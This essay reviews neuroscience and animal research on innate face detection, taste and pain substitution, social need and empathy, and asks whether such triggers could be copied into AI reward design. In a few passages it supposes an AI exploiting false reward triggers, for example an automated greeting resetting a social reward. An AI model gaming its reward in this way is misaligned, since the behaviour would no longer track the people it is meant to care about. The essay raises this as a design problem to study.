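*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes an experiment on 24 babies in their first hour of life. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor while she slowly moved one of three white, head-shaped cards to one side. One card had the black features of a face, another had scrambled features, and the third was blank. The experimenter shuffled the cards and saw only their backs. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank card for 21.

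The babies were 37 minutes old on average, so they can't have learned much about faces. But most of the effect came from having any pattern at all, which added 19 degrees, while arranging the pattern as a face added 8. *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues, 1991) describes the experiment in full, along with a second version run in another maternity hospital. The researchers concluded that both the arrangement of the features and some aspects of the features themselves mattered. Most other teams have found a similar preference, though *Newborns' preference for faces* (Turati, 2002) mentions one that did not.

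Turati's experiments suggest that newborns don't need a template of a face, because they are attracted to patterns with more features in the upper half. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024), a review from the University of Trento, presents evidence against this. Brain recordings from newborns show no general preference for top-heavy patterns, and contrast, symmetry and the outline of the head also make a difference. The disagreement hardly matters for building a substitute, because both sides describe a fixed rule about the layout of light and dark, and software can apply either one.

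More importantly, the preference doesn't last. Johnson and colleagues found that babies' tendency to follow faces declined during the second month. Morton and Johnson report that in a separate test with stationary pictures, 5-week-olds had no preference and 10-week-olds looked longest at the face. By 19 weeks, 12 of 15 babies looked at the face less than at any of the other patterns.

Morton and Johnson explain this with two mechanisms. The first, which they call CONSPEC, contains some innate information about the structure of faces and directs the newborn's gaze. The second, CONLERN, learns what people look like and begins to influence looking at about two months. This is close to Byrnes's arrangement of a crude detector that trains a better one, except that Byrnes's detectors keep working in adults, who still react to eye contact. If the innate detector stops after a few weeks, a faithful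 copy would run only at the start of training, and everything afterwards would depend on what the AI had learned in that time. But the decline doesn't prove that the detector stops, because it may keep firing after other parts of the brain have taken control of the eyes.

In most studies, newborns have already had several hours to see faces, so their preference could still be learned. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, therefore tested newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face, alongside human newborns. The Trento review reports that such chicks prefer face-like patterns. Trento researchers have also recorded neurons in young chicks that respond strongly to an upright face-like pattern and much less to an inverted one. So evolution can build an innate face detector, but the chick results don't show whether it built one in primates, and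 researchers can't record from single neurons in newborn humans.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

*Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) describes infant monkeys that were kept from seeing any face for 6 months to 2 years. When they were then shown photographs, they preferred faces, both human and monkey, and could tell individual faces apart in both species. After a month of seeing only humans or only monkeys, they were good at telling apart faces of that species but had trouble with the other. Sugita concluded that monkeys have some ability to process faces that doesn't depend on experience.

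Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three monkeys by hand while wearing welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, daily play, and furry surrogates that moved when the monkeys moved. They could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Brain scans of four normally raised monkeys showed face patches, areas of the cortex that respond more to faces than to objects, by 200 days of age. In the face-deprived monkeys, these patches were weak, inconsistent or missing, but the areas for hands, bodies and scenes were in the usual places.

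Both results can be true, because Sugita measured what monkeys look at and the scans measured how their cortex is organised. A simple detector below the cortex could draw an animal's eyes to faces even if its cortex had never specialised in them. The Trento review adds that a scanner might miss face neurons that are scattered thinly and haven't yet formed a patch.

The two studies conflict on behaviour. Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where their monkeys looked, starting at 90 days old. In 19 pictures with both faces and hands, all four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. They infer that looking at faces is learned. They also argue that Sugita's paper doesn't support an innate preference, because the deprived monkeys' preference for faces over objects was not significant by the paper's own statistics.

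If they are right about the statistics, Sugita's result is much weaker than his abstract suggests. But the comparisons also differ. People had fed these monkeys and played with them by hand every day, so a monkey could easily find faces more interesting than objects and hands more interesting than faces. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, notes that the species differ too, since Sugita used Japanese macaques and Arcaro and colleagues used rhesus macaques. It also cites work on 3-week-old rhesus monkeys raised without faces that supports an early, coarse representation of faces. Perhaps rhesus monkeys start with the preference and lose it within three months if they see no faces, but that wouldn't explain Sugita's result, because his monkeys were even older.

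The evidence fits a weak early bias toward faces that needs exposure to real faces to persist. Arcaro and colleagues object that a predisposition like this is hard to distinguish from learning. An engineer could still build such a bias by giving the AI a small reward for looking at faces early in training.

Arcaro and colleagues mention that the three deprived monkeys later joined groups of other juveniles and all fitted in normally. They did not report this as a measurement, but it may matter more for an AI than the scans do. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review from the same research programme, says that the monkeys' face areas never reached normal strength, even after they had seen faces. If the monkeys got on with others anyway, touch, play, sound and smell may have been enough to start their social lives.

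### The fast route through the midbrain

Researchers who believe in an innate template usually place it on a route from the superior colliculus through the pulvinar, a relay in the thalamus, to the amygdala. This route would be quick and coarse, and would work before the visual cortex had matured.

Some recordings from adult monkeys support this. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 605 neurons in the superior colliculus, 216 of which responded to pictures. Those neurons responded fastest to face-like patterns, three dark blobs on a bright oval, and blurring the pictures made no difference. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020) goes further and presents the superior colliculus as the site of an innate face template. According to the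 Trento review, this is premature because the neurons responded to inverted face-like patterns as well as to upright ones, whereas newborns and chicks can tell the two apart.

Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, found that neurons in the superior colliculus begin to respond more strongly to faces than to other objects within 50 milliseconds, well before the face patches do. The neurons' activity distinguished faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy. When the researchers temporarily switched off the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, the response to faces almost disappeared, so the fast route seems to pass through the visual cortex.

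A follow-up paper, *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2026), reports that switching off the relay nearly abolishes all visual responses in the superior colliculus. The neurons still fired when the monkey moved its eyes, so the procedure had not silenced them. The superior colliculus lost its response to faces because it lost nearly all its visual input. It might still compute the preference for faces itself, using signals from the early visual cortex.

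This is awkward for Byrnes, who proposes a separate visual system in the brainstem because genes can't specify in advance what cells in the cortex will come to represent. But the difficulty may not apply to the earliest stages of the cortex. Arcaro and colleagues point out that a newborn macaque's visual system already contains an orderly map of the visual field. Genes could connect a detector to this map because its layout is predictable.

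The monkeys in these recordings were not newborns, so their fast preference for faces could be partly learned. In the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face-detecting brain circuit*, Richard Krauzlis, one of the researchers, says the circuit may drive the development of more advanced face recognition. To show that, someone would have to find the circuit working in an infant before the face patches appear.

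### Faces as part of an exchange

Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe (2018), in *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, accept that a template probably guides newborns toward faces. They argue that within weeks, infants instead look at faces because they enjoy interacting with people.

Their best evidence is that babies react when a partner stops responding to them. If a parent who has been playing with a baby suddenly holds a blank, still expression, the baby looks away and seems less happy. Babies also lose interest when a live conversation switches to a recording of the same person, whose face still moves but no longer responds to them. Over a longer period, human and macaque infants with less responsive partners are less likely to look at new faces. Researchers also raised macaques with equal amounts of handling but different amounts of eye contact and lip-smacking, a friendly gesture among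 macaques. Those that had more face-to-face contact were later more sociable.

Powell and colleagues suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, registers the value of these exchanges and influences which parts of the visual cortex become face areas. In people born blind, the face areas respond to the sounds of laughing, chewing and whistling. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that they also respond when blind people explore 3D-printed faces with their fingers. Visual input alone can't explain either result. Powell and colleagues acknowledge weak points in the proposal. Connections to the medial prefrontal cortex mature slowly, most of the evidence comes from babies at least four months old, and scans of infant macaques found no response there, possibly because the scanner's detectors were at the back of the head.

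Livingstone, who led the masked-carer study, replied that her group also accepts that brain regions below the cortex drive an early period of looking at faces, but rejects an actual face template. Her group and Powell's agree that rewards teach infants to keep looking at faces, but disagree about whether the brain has special connections for this.

If they are right about the rewards, a face detector is the wrong thing to copy, or at least not enough. The engineer would have to reward the exchange itself. Part of this is easy to measure. One could score how responsive a partner is by subtracting two probabilities:

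contingency = P(partner responds, given that I act) − P(partner responds, given that I don't)

Suppose a mother smiles in 70% of the moments after her baby coos and in 20% of other moments. Her contingency score is the difference, 0.5. A recording of the mother smiles equally often whether or not the baby has just cooed, so it scores 0, and a baby that cared about contingency would turn away from it. But a software compiler that answers every command and is otherwise silent scores 1, so an AI rewarded for contingency alone would prefer a compiler to a mother.

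Real exchanges also include touch, warmth and a friendly tone of voice. An engineer would need a detector to distinguish people from other responsive things, and other rewards to make people's company pleasant for the AI. A body supplies some of those rewards, so an AI without one would need substitutes for them too.

### Voices

The evidence for learning is stronger for voices. In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer reported that babies a few days old would change the rhythm of their sucking to hear a recording of their mother rather than another woman. Genes can't contain the sound of a particular woman's voice, and the babies had heard little of their mother since birth, so they must have learned her voice largely in the womb, where they hear it more than any other.

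The womb reduces the need for an innate voice detector. A fetus is always with its mother, so a rule as simple as "prefer the voice you have heard most" will pick her out. In a data centre, the same rule would pick out whatever audio the AI had processed most, so the engineer would have to control what it heard first.

Babies also have a more general preference that would be easier to copy. Powell and colleagues cite evidence that, from the first weeks, babies prefer the high, sing-song speech adults use with infants to ordinary adult speech. By five months, they pay more attention to faces they have previously seen paired with such speech. The speech seems to give value to the face, as Powell and colleagues would expect. A program could detect the pitch and melody of this kind of speech without understanding the words.

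Adults might have innate triggers for responding to babies. In *A specific and rapid neural signature for parental instinct*, Kringelbach, Lehtonen and colleagues showed adults photographs of unfamiliar infants and adults, matched for emotion and attractiveness. About 130 milliseconds after an infant's face appeared, activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in reward. Adult faces produced no such response. The speed of the response doesn't show that it is innate, because the viewers had decades of experience with babies. Studies of how mothers' brains respond to crying have the same problem, since a mother has usually learned what a cry means.

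### Knowing that someone is there and knowing how they feel

In Byrnes's circuit, detecting a person and reading that person's feelings are separate steps, and an innate template would replace only the first.

Some researchers have credited the fast midbrain route with both. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, in *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, noted that they knew of no direct evidence from neurons for expression reading there when they set out to look for signs of it. The Trento review reports that neurons in the adult amygdala do respond to expressions. But Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem, so on his account they would have learned those responses.

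An engineer could try to skip the learning by training a classifier on expressions. Whether this would work depends on how reliably expressions show emotions, which psychologists have long disputed. Paul Ekman argued that a few basic emotions, such as anger, fear and disgust, each have a typical expression that people in every culture can recognise. Barrett, who holds that the brain constructs emotions, argues that expressions vary too much between people and situations for that. People scowl when they are concentrating, and they are often angry without scowling. Ekman's supporters can reply that people hide or exaggerate their expressions to suit the company. That is true, but the classifier would still have only the displayed expression to work from.

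Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people are angry 5% of the time, and that they scowl in 30% of their angry moments and 5% of their other moments. An AI that took every scowl for anger would be right only 24% of the time. If someone had just insulted the person, so that anger was already 50% likely, the same scowl would raise the probability to 86%. Knowing about the insult raises the probability of anger more than seeing the scowl does.

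The experiment with computer sketches fits this, because some viewers smiled for reasons unrelated to the drawings. Even if Ekman is right about what an unguarded face does, an expression classifier would still be a poor source for the "inferred feeling" in Byrnes's circuit. A language model could supply the context, because it has learned a great deal about insults and how people take them. Reading feelings may therefore be harder to copy from biology than face detection, but easier to get from human data.

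### An experiment that would decide it

Powell and colleagues describe how upbringing could test their view of face areas. Some infants would see plenty of faces, but only as still photographs paired with juice, apart from any social contact. Others would have warm, responsive partners who presented a different visual display in place of a face. If face areas depend on social exchange, they should develop abnormally in the first group and might specialise in the display in the second.

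The masked-carer study covered half of this experiment, because its monkeys had social contact without seeing faces. Hands became important to them, but the brain areas that respond to hands stayed in their usual place and did not clearly take over the area that normally responds to faces. This counts somewhat against Powell and colleagues, though hands also differ from faces in shape. The masks would have been a better test, since they were where a face would normally be during play, but the scans compared only faces, hands, bodies, scenes and objects.

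For an AI, the infants' preferences matter more than their face areas. Researchers could let each infant choose between an unfamiliar face and the display that had responded to the infant, and see which it went to when frightened. They could also record from the superior colliculus in newborn monkeys that had never seen a face. Neurons that preferred upright faces to inverted ones from the first day would be strong evidence for a template, which an ordinary classifier could replace in an AI. But if infants without social exchange ignored faces, and the others ran to the display, engineers would do better to work on what makes an exchange rewarding.

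## Can a trigger be swapped without changing what follows?

Researchers have replaced the trigger for a taste or a pain in mice, at several points between the sensor and the animal's response. This is quicker than raising infant monkeys without letting them see faces, which takes months. Nearly all of the researchers chose substitutes that fire in the wrong situations, because they wanted to separate the signal from its usual cause. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an artificial sensor can recognise sugar or a friend, but much more about what happens after a substitute fires.

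### A new receptor in an old taste cell

Taste buds contain separate cells for sweet and bitter. Researchers in the laboratories of Charles Zuker and Nicholas Ryba gave the sweet cells of mice an extra receptor that responds to spiradoline, a synthetic drug that mice normally can't taste. The engineered mice sought out the drug.

Mueller (2005), in *The receptors and coding logic for bitter taste*, then put the same receptor into bitter cells. A drug in the food switched the receptor on three days before testing, so the mice had little time to learn anything about spiradoline. They strongly avoided it, while mice without the working receptor ignored it even at 100 times the effective concentration. Mueller also put a human bitter receptor into sweet cells, and those mice were strongly attracted to a compound that people find bitter. Each group had only eight mice, but the effects were large.

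The valuation therefore depends on which cell is active, whatever chemical activated it, and doesn't depend on practice. Mueller studied mice whose bitter cells could not send signals and repaired the cells only in adulthood, long after the taste system had developed. The mice then avoided bitter substances normally, so the connection from bitter cells to avoidance had formed without bitter input.

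Hunger should also affect the response to a substitute trigger at this point, because it acts beyond the taste nerves. Fu and colleagues found that it affects responses to bitter as well as sweet. A hungry mouse with the drug receptor in its sweet-sensing cells should therefore want spiradoline more than a full mouse does, even though the drug doesn't relieve hunger. Mueller did not test this, or how the mice responded to the drug after weeks of drinking it.

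Some taste cells respond to several tastes, according to the review *Sweet Taste Is Complex*. In *Physiological and Behavioral Responses to Optogenetic Stimulation*, Wilson, Vandenbeuch and Kinnamon (2019) used light in place of a taste to activate cells that may respond to sour, salt, carbonation and water. Their mice slightly avoided the light, whereas mice in an earlier report responded to such light by drinking steadily. A swap gives a clear result only when the cell's signal has one clear effect, and an engineer copying a less familiar trigger might not know whether its signal does.

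### Further along the pathway

Taste cells live for only 5 to 20 days, so new ones must keep connecting to the right nerve cells. Lee, Macpherson and colleagues (2017) studied how this happens in *Rewiring the taste system*. Sweet and bitter cells produce different semaphorins, molecules that guide nerve connections. When bitter cells produced the sweet version, nerve cells that usually respond to sweet began to detect bitter, according to HHMI, the medical institute that employs Zuker. The Kavli Foundation's *How the Tongue Keeps Its Tastes Straight* adds that the mice did not avoid bitter water. This result is weaker than Mueller's, since not avoiding bitter water is different from liking it. Perhaps some bitter cells kept their old connections and the two signals partly cancelled out.

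Researchers have added sweetness by stimulating the brainstem instead of the tongue. *Satb2 neurons in the parabrachial nucleus mediate taste perception* describes mice whose licks triggered a light that activated a set of taste neurons. The mice licked weak saccharin more when the light came with it, and they preferred water with the light to water without it. The light didn't change how much they licked bitter quinine. So a signal that makes water more appealing doesn't simply add the same appeal to whatever else the animal tastes.

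The last swap in this series removes food and drink altogether. *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* describes mice in a two-chamber box, where entering one chamber switched on a light that stimulated part of the taste cortex. The mice preferred that chamber if the light activated the sweet area and avoided it if the light activated the bitter area.

Zuker said of these findings, in Scientific American's *A Matter of Taste*, that "taste is really in your brain". A later study found that the sweet and bitter areas connect to separate targets in the amygdala. For an engineer, this means any sensor could feed the reward circuit, provided the circuit already exists and the engineer knows where to connect the sensor.

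### Pain without the unpleasantness

A damage alarm can work perfectly and still be a poor substitute for pain. Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018) showed why in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, by removing the unpleasantness and leaving the rest of pain in place.

They first used miniature microscopes to watch neurons in the basolateral amygdala of nine mice. Pinpricks, heat and cold activated overlapping sets of neurons, together about 24% of the active cells. In other mice, they tagged the neurons that responded to pinpricks so that a drug could silence them later. With those neurons silent, the mice still detected a painful stimulus and pulled the paw away, but they did less to tend the paw or escape (14 mice per group).

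In a longer test, mice spent an hour on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. The six control mice soon learned to stay away from the ends, while the seven with silenced neurons went there more often and stayed longer. These seven behaved normally in a standard test of anxiety, so the silencing had not simply made them bold.

Corder and colleagues cite similar effects in people. Damage to this part of the amygdala can leave a person able to recognise a painful stimulus without minding it. Damage to the touch areas of the cortex can make a pain harder to locate and describe but no less unpleasant. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions* reports a similar division in mice with facial nerve pain, where one group of neurons in the thalamus handles the pain signal and another handles the anxiety that comes with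 it.

A robot with Asada's touch sensor and a withdrawal reflex would be much like the silenced mice. Its sensor would fire at the right moments, and it would pull its arm away from a hot stove, but nothing would make it avoid the stove next time.

Nerve injury causes the reverse problem, giving a harmless event the value of a harmful one. After Corder and colleagues damaged a nerve in the leg, light touch activated nearly four times as many of the pain-related neurons as before, and mice tried to escape from it. When the researchers tagged and silenced the neurons that light touch now activated, the paw stayed oversensitive, but the mice tried to escape far less often and showed almost no preference between a cold floor and a neutral one. The unpleasantness had transferred to a new trigger at full strength. An engineer wants a substitute trigger to have this effect, but the same effect makes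 a badly chosen substitute dangerous.

### Sweetness without sugar

The taste swaps were too brief to show whether animals keep wanting a substitute that doesn't benefit them. Sweeteners provide a longer test. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, describes an experiment by Tan and others (2020) in which mice had 48 hours to choose between a bottle of glucose and a bottle of acesulfame K, an artificial sweetener. The mice drank similar amounts of each at first, but by the end they strongly preferred the glucose.

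The mice learned this from the gut. Both drinks tasted about equally good at the start, so they could not have learned it by taste. Glucose in the intestine activated a group of neurons in the brainstem, but the sweetener did not. Cutting the vagus nerve in the neck, which carries signals from the gut, blocked the response. When the researchers silenced the pathway, mice no longer developed the preference for sugar but were still attracted to sweet things.

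A simple learning rule shows why the first sip is a poor test of a substitute. Suppose a drink's value *V* moves a fifth of the way toward the reward it provides each time the animal drinks it:

new *V* = old *V* + 0.2 × (reward − old *V*)

In this example, both drinks start with a value of 1 for their sweetness. The sweetener always gives a reward of 1, while sugar gives 2 because the gut adds 1. Sugar's value rises to 1.2 after one drink, 1.67 after five and 1.89 after ten, while the sweetener's stays at 1. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. An engineer who compared the drinks only on first exposure would find equal values and wrongly conclude that the sweetener was a perfect substitute.

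The gut also measures energy only indirectly. Mice developed a similar preference for MDG, a relative of glucose that the gut absorbs in the same way but the body can't burn for energy. Fructose contains about as much energy as glucose, but it did not stimulate the gut cells that signal to the vagus. The body uses this indirect measure to correct another one, taste, and this works because mice in the wild rarely encounter MDG. An AI under strong pressure to find unusual ways of earning reward could not rely on false triggers being so rare.

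Researchers still dispute how the gut signal reaches the brain. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) report that silencing such cells in the gut lining blocked a learned preference for sucrose over the sweetener sucralose. But several other teams cut branches of the vagus below the diaphragm and found that animals could still learn to prefer flavours paired with glucose. There may be a second route, perhaps through the blood.

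*Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* notes that glucose delivered to the stomach or intestine can make rodents prefer a flavour even when they taste nothing sweet. This looks inconsistent with the experiment in which thirsty animals showed no interest in a key that sent water straight to the stomach. Perhaps the results differ because these rodents tasted the flavour around the time the glucose arrived, so they could associate the later signal with a recent taste. The review cautions that the rodent findings don't establish how children choose food.

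### Reward without any need

In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a reward that, unlike a sweetener, did not resemble food. The rats could press one lever to get food and another to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, but the food lever worked for only an hour a day. Some rats spent so much of that hour on the stimulation that they starved.

Electrical stimulation bypasses the tongue and the gut, and its reward also seems to shrink much less than food's does as an animal fills up. With Keramati and Gutkin's squared drive, a lever press worth a constant 100 points would be more rewarding than a 2-unit meal until the agent was 26 units short of energy. An agent with a set point of 20 would die before reaching that deficit.

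The rats had to choose because the feeding time was short. With food available all day, an animal could press the lever for hours and still eat enough. Even so, the experiment separates reward from hunger, which the taste swaps had left connected. Hunger still affects a substitute connected at the tongue, but it may not affect one connected directly to reward. An engineer worried about false triggers might want to deliver reward at the last possible stage, where less can go wrong, but the reward would then no longer depend on need.

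### Company without companions

Hunger and pain are very different from concern for other people. The need for company is closer, but a timer that imitated this need in an AI would need something to reset it. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for what resets that need in mice.

Researchers separated adult sister mice for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the separation, the more time the isolated mouse spent interacting with its sister, though the effect stopped growing after five days. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days alone. The researchers found two sets of neurons in the hypothalamus involved in this response. One is active during isolation, and mice avoided a chamber where light activated these neurons. The other becomes active at reunion,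 and mice preferred a chamber where light activated that set.

An artificial signal can replace isolation as the trigger for loneliness in mice. Activating the isolation neurons made mice seek company even when they had been living in a group. Activating them before a meeting also made the mice more sociable afterwards, and longer activation had a larger effect.

Liu and colleagues tested which sense tells a mouse that it has company by putting a divider with narrow slots across a cage, with one mouse on one side and two on the other. The single mouse could hear and smell the others but not touch them. After three days, it behaved much like a mouse that had been completely alone. Mice of this strain, called FVB, go blind, but sighted mice of a related strain responded to ordinary isolation in the same way, so mice don't need sight to become lonely. The experiment could not test whether seeing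 a companion would make them less lonely, which is the question that matters for an AI that would meet people mainly through a camera.

Touch does help satisfy the need for contact. Reunited mice took longer to satisfy that need when a drug dulled the touch sensors in their skin. Liu and colleagues also built tunnels with a soft lining, taking the idea from Harry Harlow's work with cloth mothers. After a day alone, FVB mice preferred a soft tunnel to a bare plastic one. Thirty trips through soft tunnels, which took about ten minutes, reduced their interest in a sister at the next meeting, while thirty trips through bare tunnels did not.

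Soft touch quietened more than 90% of the isolation neurons but activated only about 35% of the reunion neurons. These percentages are rough because the researchers recorded just 15 isolation neurons and 27 reunion neurons. The cloth seems to have relieved loneliness better than it imitated company.

The tunnel relieved the mice's social need, which left them less reason to look for other mice. A social reward for an AI could have the same problem. If any friendly-sounding message could reset the AI's loneliness timer, an automated greeting would leave it less reason to seek out people. A weaker substitute that left the need partly unmet might do more to keep the AI interested in people.

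Mice that lacked certain touch neurons from birth responded less to isolation than normal mice did, although one might expect animals that couldn't feel company to be permanently lonely. Liu and colleagues think that losing these neurons makes a mouse less sensitive to its social surroundings and so hampers the development of its need for company. If that is right, an AI without any counterpart to touch might never develop a craving for company, rather than having one it couldn't satisfy.

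C57 mice, which respond less strongly to isolation, showed no preference for the soft tunnel. Either touch matters less to these mice or a soft tunnel doesn't provide the kind of touch they want. An engineer copying social reward from mice would have to choose a strain, and would face a similar choice with humans, who vary at least as much.

### Mothers made of cloth

None of the mouse experiments followed an animal from infancy to adulthood, so they can't show whether a substitute trigger leads to the same values later. The closest evidence comes from experiments Harlow published in 1958, in which infant rhesus monkeys lived with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Even when only the wire mother provided milk, the infants spent most of their time on the cloth one and went to the wire one to feed. When frightened, they ran to the cloth mother and clung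 to it.

Cloth was an excellent substitute, judged by what the infants liked and where they went for safety. But Harlow and his colleagues found that monkeys raised with surrogates and no playmates grew up socially inept and had difficulty mating. Many of the females that did have babies ignored or attacked them, so their early attachment to something soft had not led them to care for their own infants.

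The cloth may not explain the damage to these monkeys, which had also lacked a real mother's discipline, the company of other infants and nearly everything else in a normal childhood. Harlow's group found that regular play with other young monkeys prevented much of the damage, even without a real mother. The monkeys in the face-deprivation study, which had daily play with masked carers, also fitted in with others later. Cloth may have adequately replaced the comfort of a mother's body but nothing else she provides. If so, a designer would need to identify all the triggers before replacing one.

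William Mason and Gershon Berkson (1975) gave some infant monkeys a stationary artificial mother and others an otherwise similar one that a motor moved around. Monkeys with the stationary one commonly developed the repetitive rocking often seen in isolated infants, but those with the moving one did not.

The surrogate moved on its own irregular schedule, whatever the infant did, so its contingency score would have been about 0, like that of a recorded mother. The result therefore doesn't show that a good substitute must respond to the infant, although people sometimes take it as evidence of that. The infant did have to respond to the surrogate, which gave it something to chase, hold on to and avoid. The absence of rocking, a sign of disturbance, also doesn't show that a monkey has learned to care about anyone.

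### How far the pattern holds

Together, the experiments suggest that an animal's immediate liking persists when the trigger is swapped, but its later behaviour depends on whether the substitute tracks the animal's need and responds to the animal.

| Substitute | Immediate valuation | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Drug receptor in sweet or bitter cells | Same as for sweet or bitter | Not tested |
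| Light on the taste cortex | Approach or avoidance, as for the taste | Not tested |
| Sweetener in place of sugar | About the same | Mice switch to sugar within 48 hours |
| MDG in place of sugar | Similar | Mice come to prefer it to sweetener, as they do sugar |
| Electrical brain stimulation | Can exceed that of food | Some rats starve when time is short |
| Soft tunnel in place of a companion | Relieves much of the need in one strain | Less interest in a companion soon afterwards |
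| Cloth mother | Infants cling to it | Poor social and maternal behaviour without playmates |
| Moving surrogate | Infants cling to it | No habitual rocking |

The first half of the pattern has good support, though in every successful swap, the researchers connected the substitute to a working circuit that evolution had already built. They showed that one part of the circuit is replaceable, but not that an engineer could build the others. In the silenced mice, the researchers instead removed a part beyond the sensor, and the immediate valuation was lost.

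Support for the second half is uneven. The sweetener shows that an animal can learn to tell a substitute from the real thing when a second signal tracks what the body receives. MDG shows that the second signal only has to appear to track the need. Nothing in the table tests responsiveness. To test it, Mason and Berkson would have needed a third group whose surrogate moved in response to what the infant did, and other infants whose surrogates made the same movements at times unrelated to their behaviour.

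A further problem is that "later" means two days for the mice with sugar and several years for Harlow's monkeys. The mouse result comes from a controlled comparison but concerns only which bottle a mouse prefers. The monkey result concerns how an animal treats others, which is the sort of value that matters for AI, but many things changed at once in that comparison.

### What does not carry over to an AI

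Some of what happened to these animals depended on biology that an AI need not share. A young monkey's brain matures on a schedule, so missing an experience at a particular age may do damage. Isolation also puts an infant monkey under severe stress. A program trained with a bad substitute might become indifferent to others, but there is no particular reason to expect counterparts to the monkeys' other behaviors, such as rocking back and forth or attacking their young.

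An AI also has a different starting point. Mueller's mice already had an avoidance circuit for a signal they had never received. In a reinforcement learning program, the programmer makes a signal good or bad by giving it a plus or minus sign. Immediate valuation took years of genetic engineering to demonstrate in mice, but we would learn almost nothing from seeing it in an AI. A system that begins with a trained language model already knows a great deal about mothers, friends and loneliness, while Harlow's infants had never met another monkey. The system's later behaviour might come mostly from that knowledge rather than from the substitute.

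The argument from learning still applies to an AI without a gut or a mother, because any learner that updates its estimates can value two rewards equally on first exposure and differently after a hundred. So showing that an AI likes the right things on the first day is weak evidence about what it will like later.

### An experiment with artificial learners

Researchers could use simulated agents to run the comparison that the monkey studies lacked. The agents would live among partners that had their own needs and sometimes ran short of food. A reference group of agents would have simulated bodies with a sense of touch. Their need for company would grow while they were alone, and contact would relieve it and produce a reward.

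Four more groups would have no sense of touch. A camera-like detector would give them a reward when a partner came near. For half of these agents, the reward would shrink as the need was met, and for the other half it would be a fixed bonus. Some partners would react to the learner, while others would repeat movements recorded during another agent's training, so they would approach just as often but never in response to the learner. With 20 runs in each of the five groups, the experiment would take 100 runs. Researchers would have to adjust the bonuses so that every group earned about the same total reward, since otherwise a difference between groups might reflect only how much reward each had received.

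In the early test, learners would choose between a partner and a neutral object after brief training. If the pattern from animals holds, all five groups should choose the partner. The late test would come after long training, with the reward switched off and learning stopped. An unfamiliar partner would run out of food where the detector couldn't register it, leaving only an indirect sign such as an empty store. The researchers would count how often the learner gave up some of its own food to help. They could also offer a moving cut-out that set off the detector, to see whether learners abandoned real partners for it.

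Agents that grew up with recordings might fail the late test because they had never seen an action make a difference to anyone. To rule this out, the researchers could first reward every agent for learning to deliver food, using a machine in place of a partner, and then stop rewarding it. If an agent knew how to help and still didn't, that would be evidence about its preferences.

If only the agents with responsive partners and a reward tied to need behaved like the reference group, the pattern would have passed its first proper test. If agents raised with recordings helped just as often, responsiveness would matter less than people have concluded from the surrogate studies. If the reference group itself did not help, then even the original trigger would have failed to produce concern for others in this kind of learner, and we could not expect a substitute to do better. Repeating the experiment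 with agents built on a language model would show how much of the difference between the groups disappears when the learner already knows what an empty food store means to someone else.

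## Does concern for others need a self that can be hurt?

An agent needs some reason to care about a stranger's hunger before it will give up its own food. Asada traces that reason to the helper's own pain. Byrnes's account of people is similar, since the predictor that detects Zoe's stress has learned from the employee's own stress. If concern always depends on such feelings, an AI that cannot be hurt will not care about anyone, however well it recognises faces or understands emails.

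It is less clear how one's own pain would turn into concern for someone else's. This might happen by itself in any system that learns to predict rewards, in which case an engineer would only have to supply the pain. Or the brain might need special machinery to keep the pain and the concern connected, which an engineer would also have to build.

### Empathy as a mistake in generalising

Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and neuroscience, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy arises by itself. Millidge starts from a view of the brain close to Byrnes's, in which learned predictors have to estimate reward even in new or imagined situations, because nobody can experience every situation.

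A brain that kept "I burn my hand" entirely separate from "Ahmed burns his hand" would have to store every such concept twice and need about twice as much experience to learn them. Millidge expects a sensible learner to use many of the same neurons for both. A predictor trained on a person's own burns should then forecast something bad when Ahmed burns his hand. The forecast is a mistake, because that person's hand is fine, but it gives someone with purely selfish rewards a reason to want Ahmed not to get burned.

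Millidge thinks two predictors in the brain make this mistake. One estimates reward, and its mistakes produce the wish to help. The other, centred on the amygdala, predicts bodily reactions such as flinching, and its mistakes make people wince at a stranger's injury. Working out what others think and feel is a separate skill that any good predictive model should acquire. An AI that had this skill but didn't make these mistakes could simulate someone's distress perfectly without being moved by it.

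If Millidge is right, empathy should be stronger toward those who resemble oneself. He cites research showing that people feel less empathy for species that are more evolutionarily distant from humans. This fits his theory, though an innate detector tuned to human faces and voices would produce much the same pattern. His theory also implies that psychopaths have faulty predictors in general, and he points out that they often learn poorly from punishment. He leaves open whether larger models would be more empathetic, since they might generalise more widely or draw finer distinctions.

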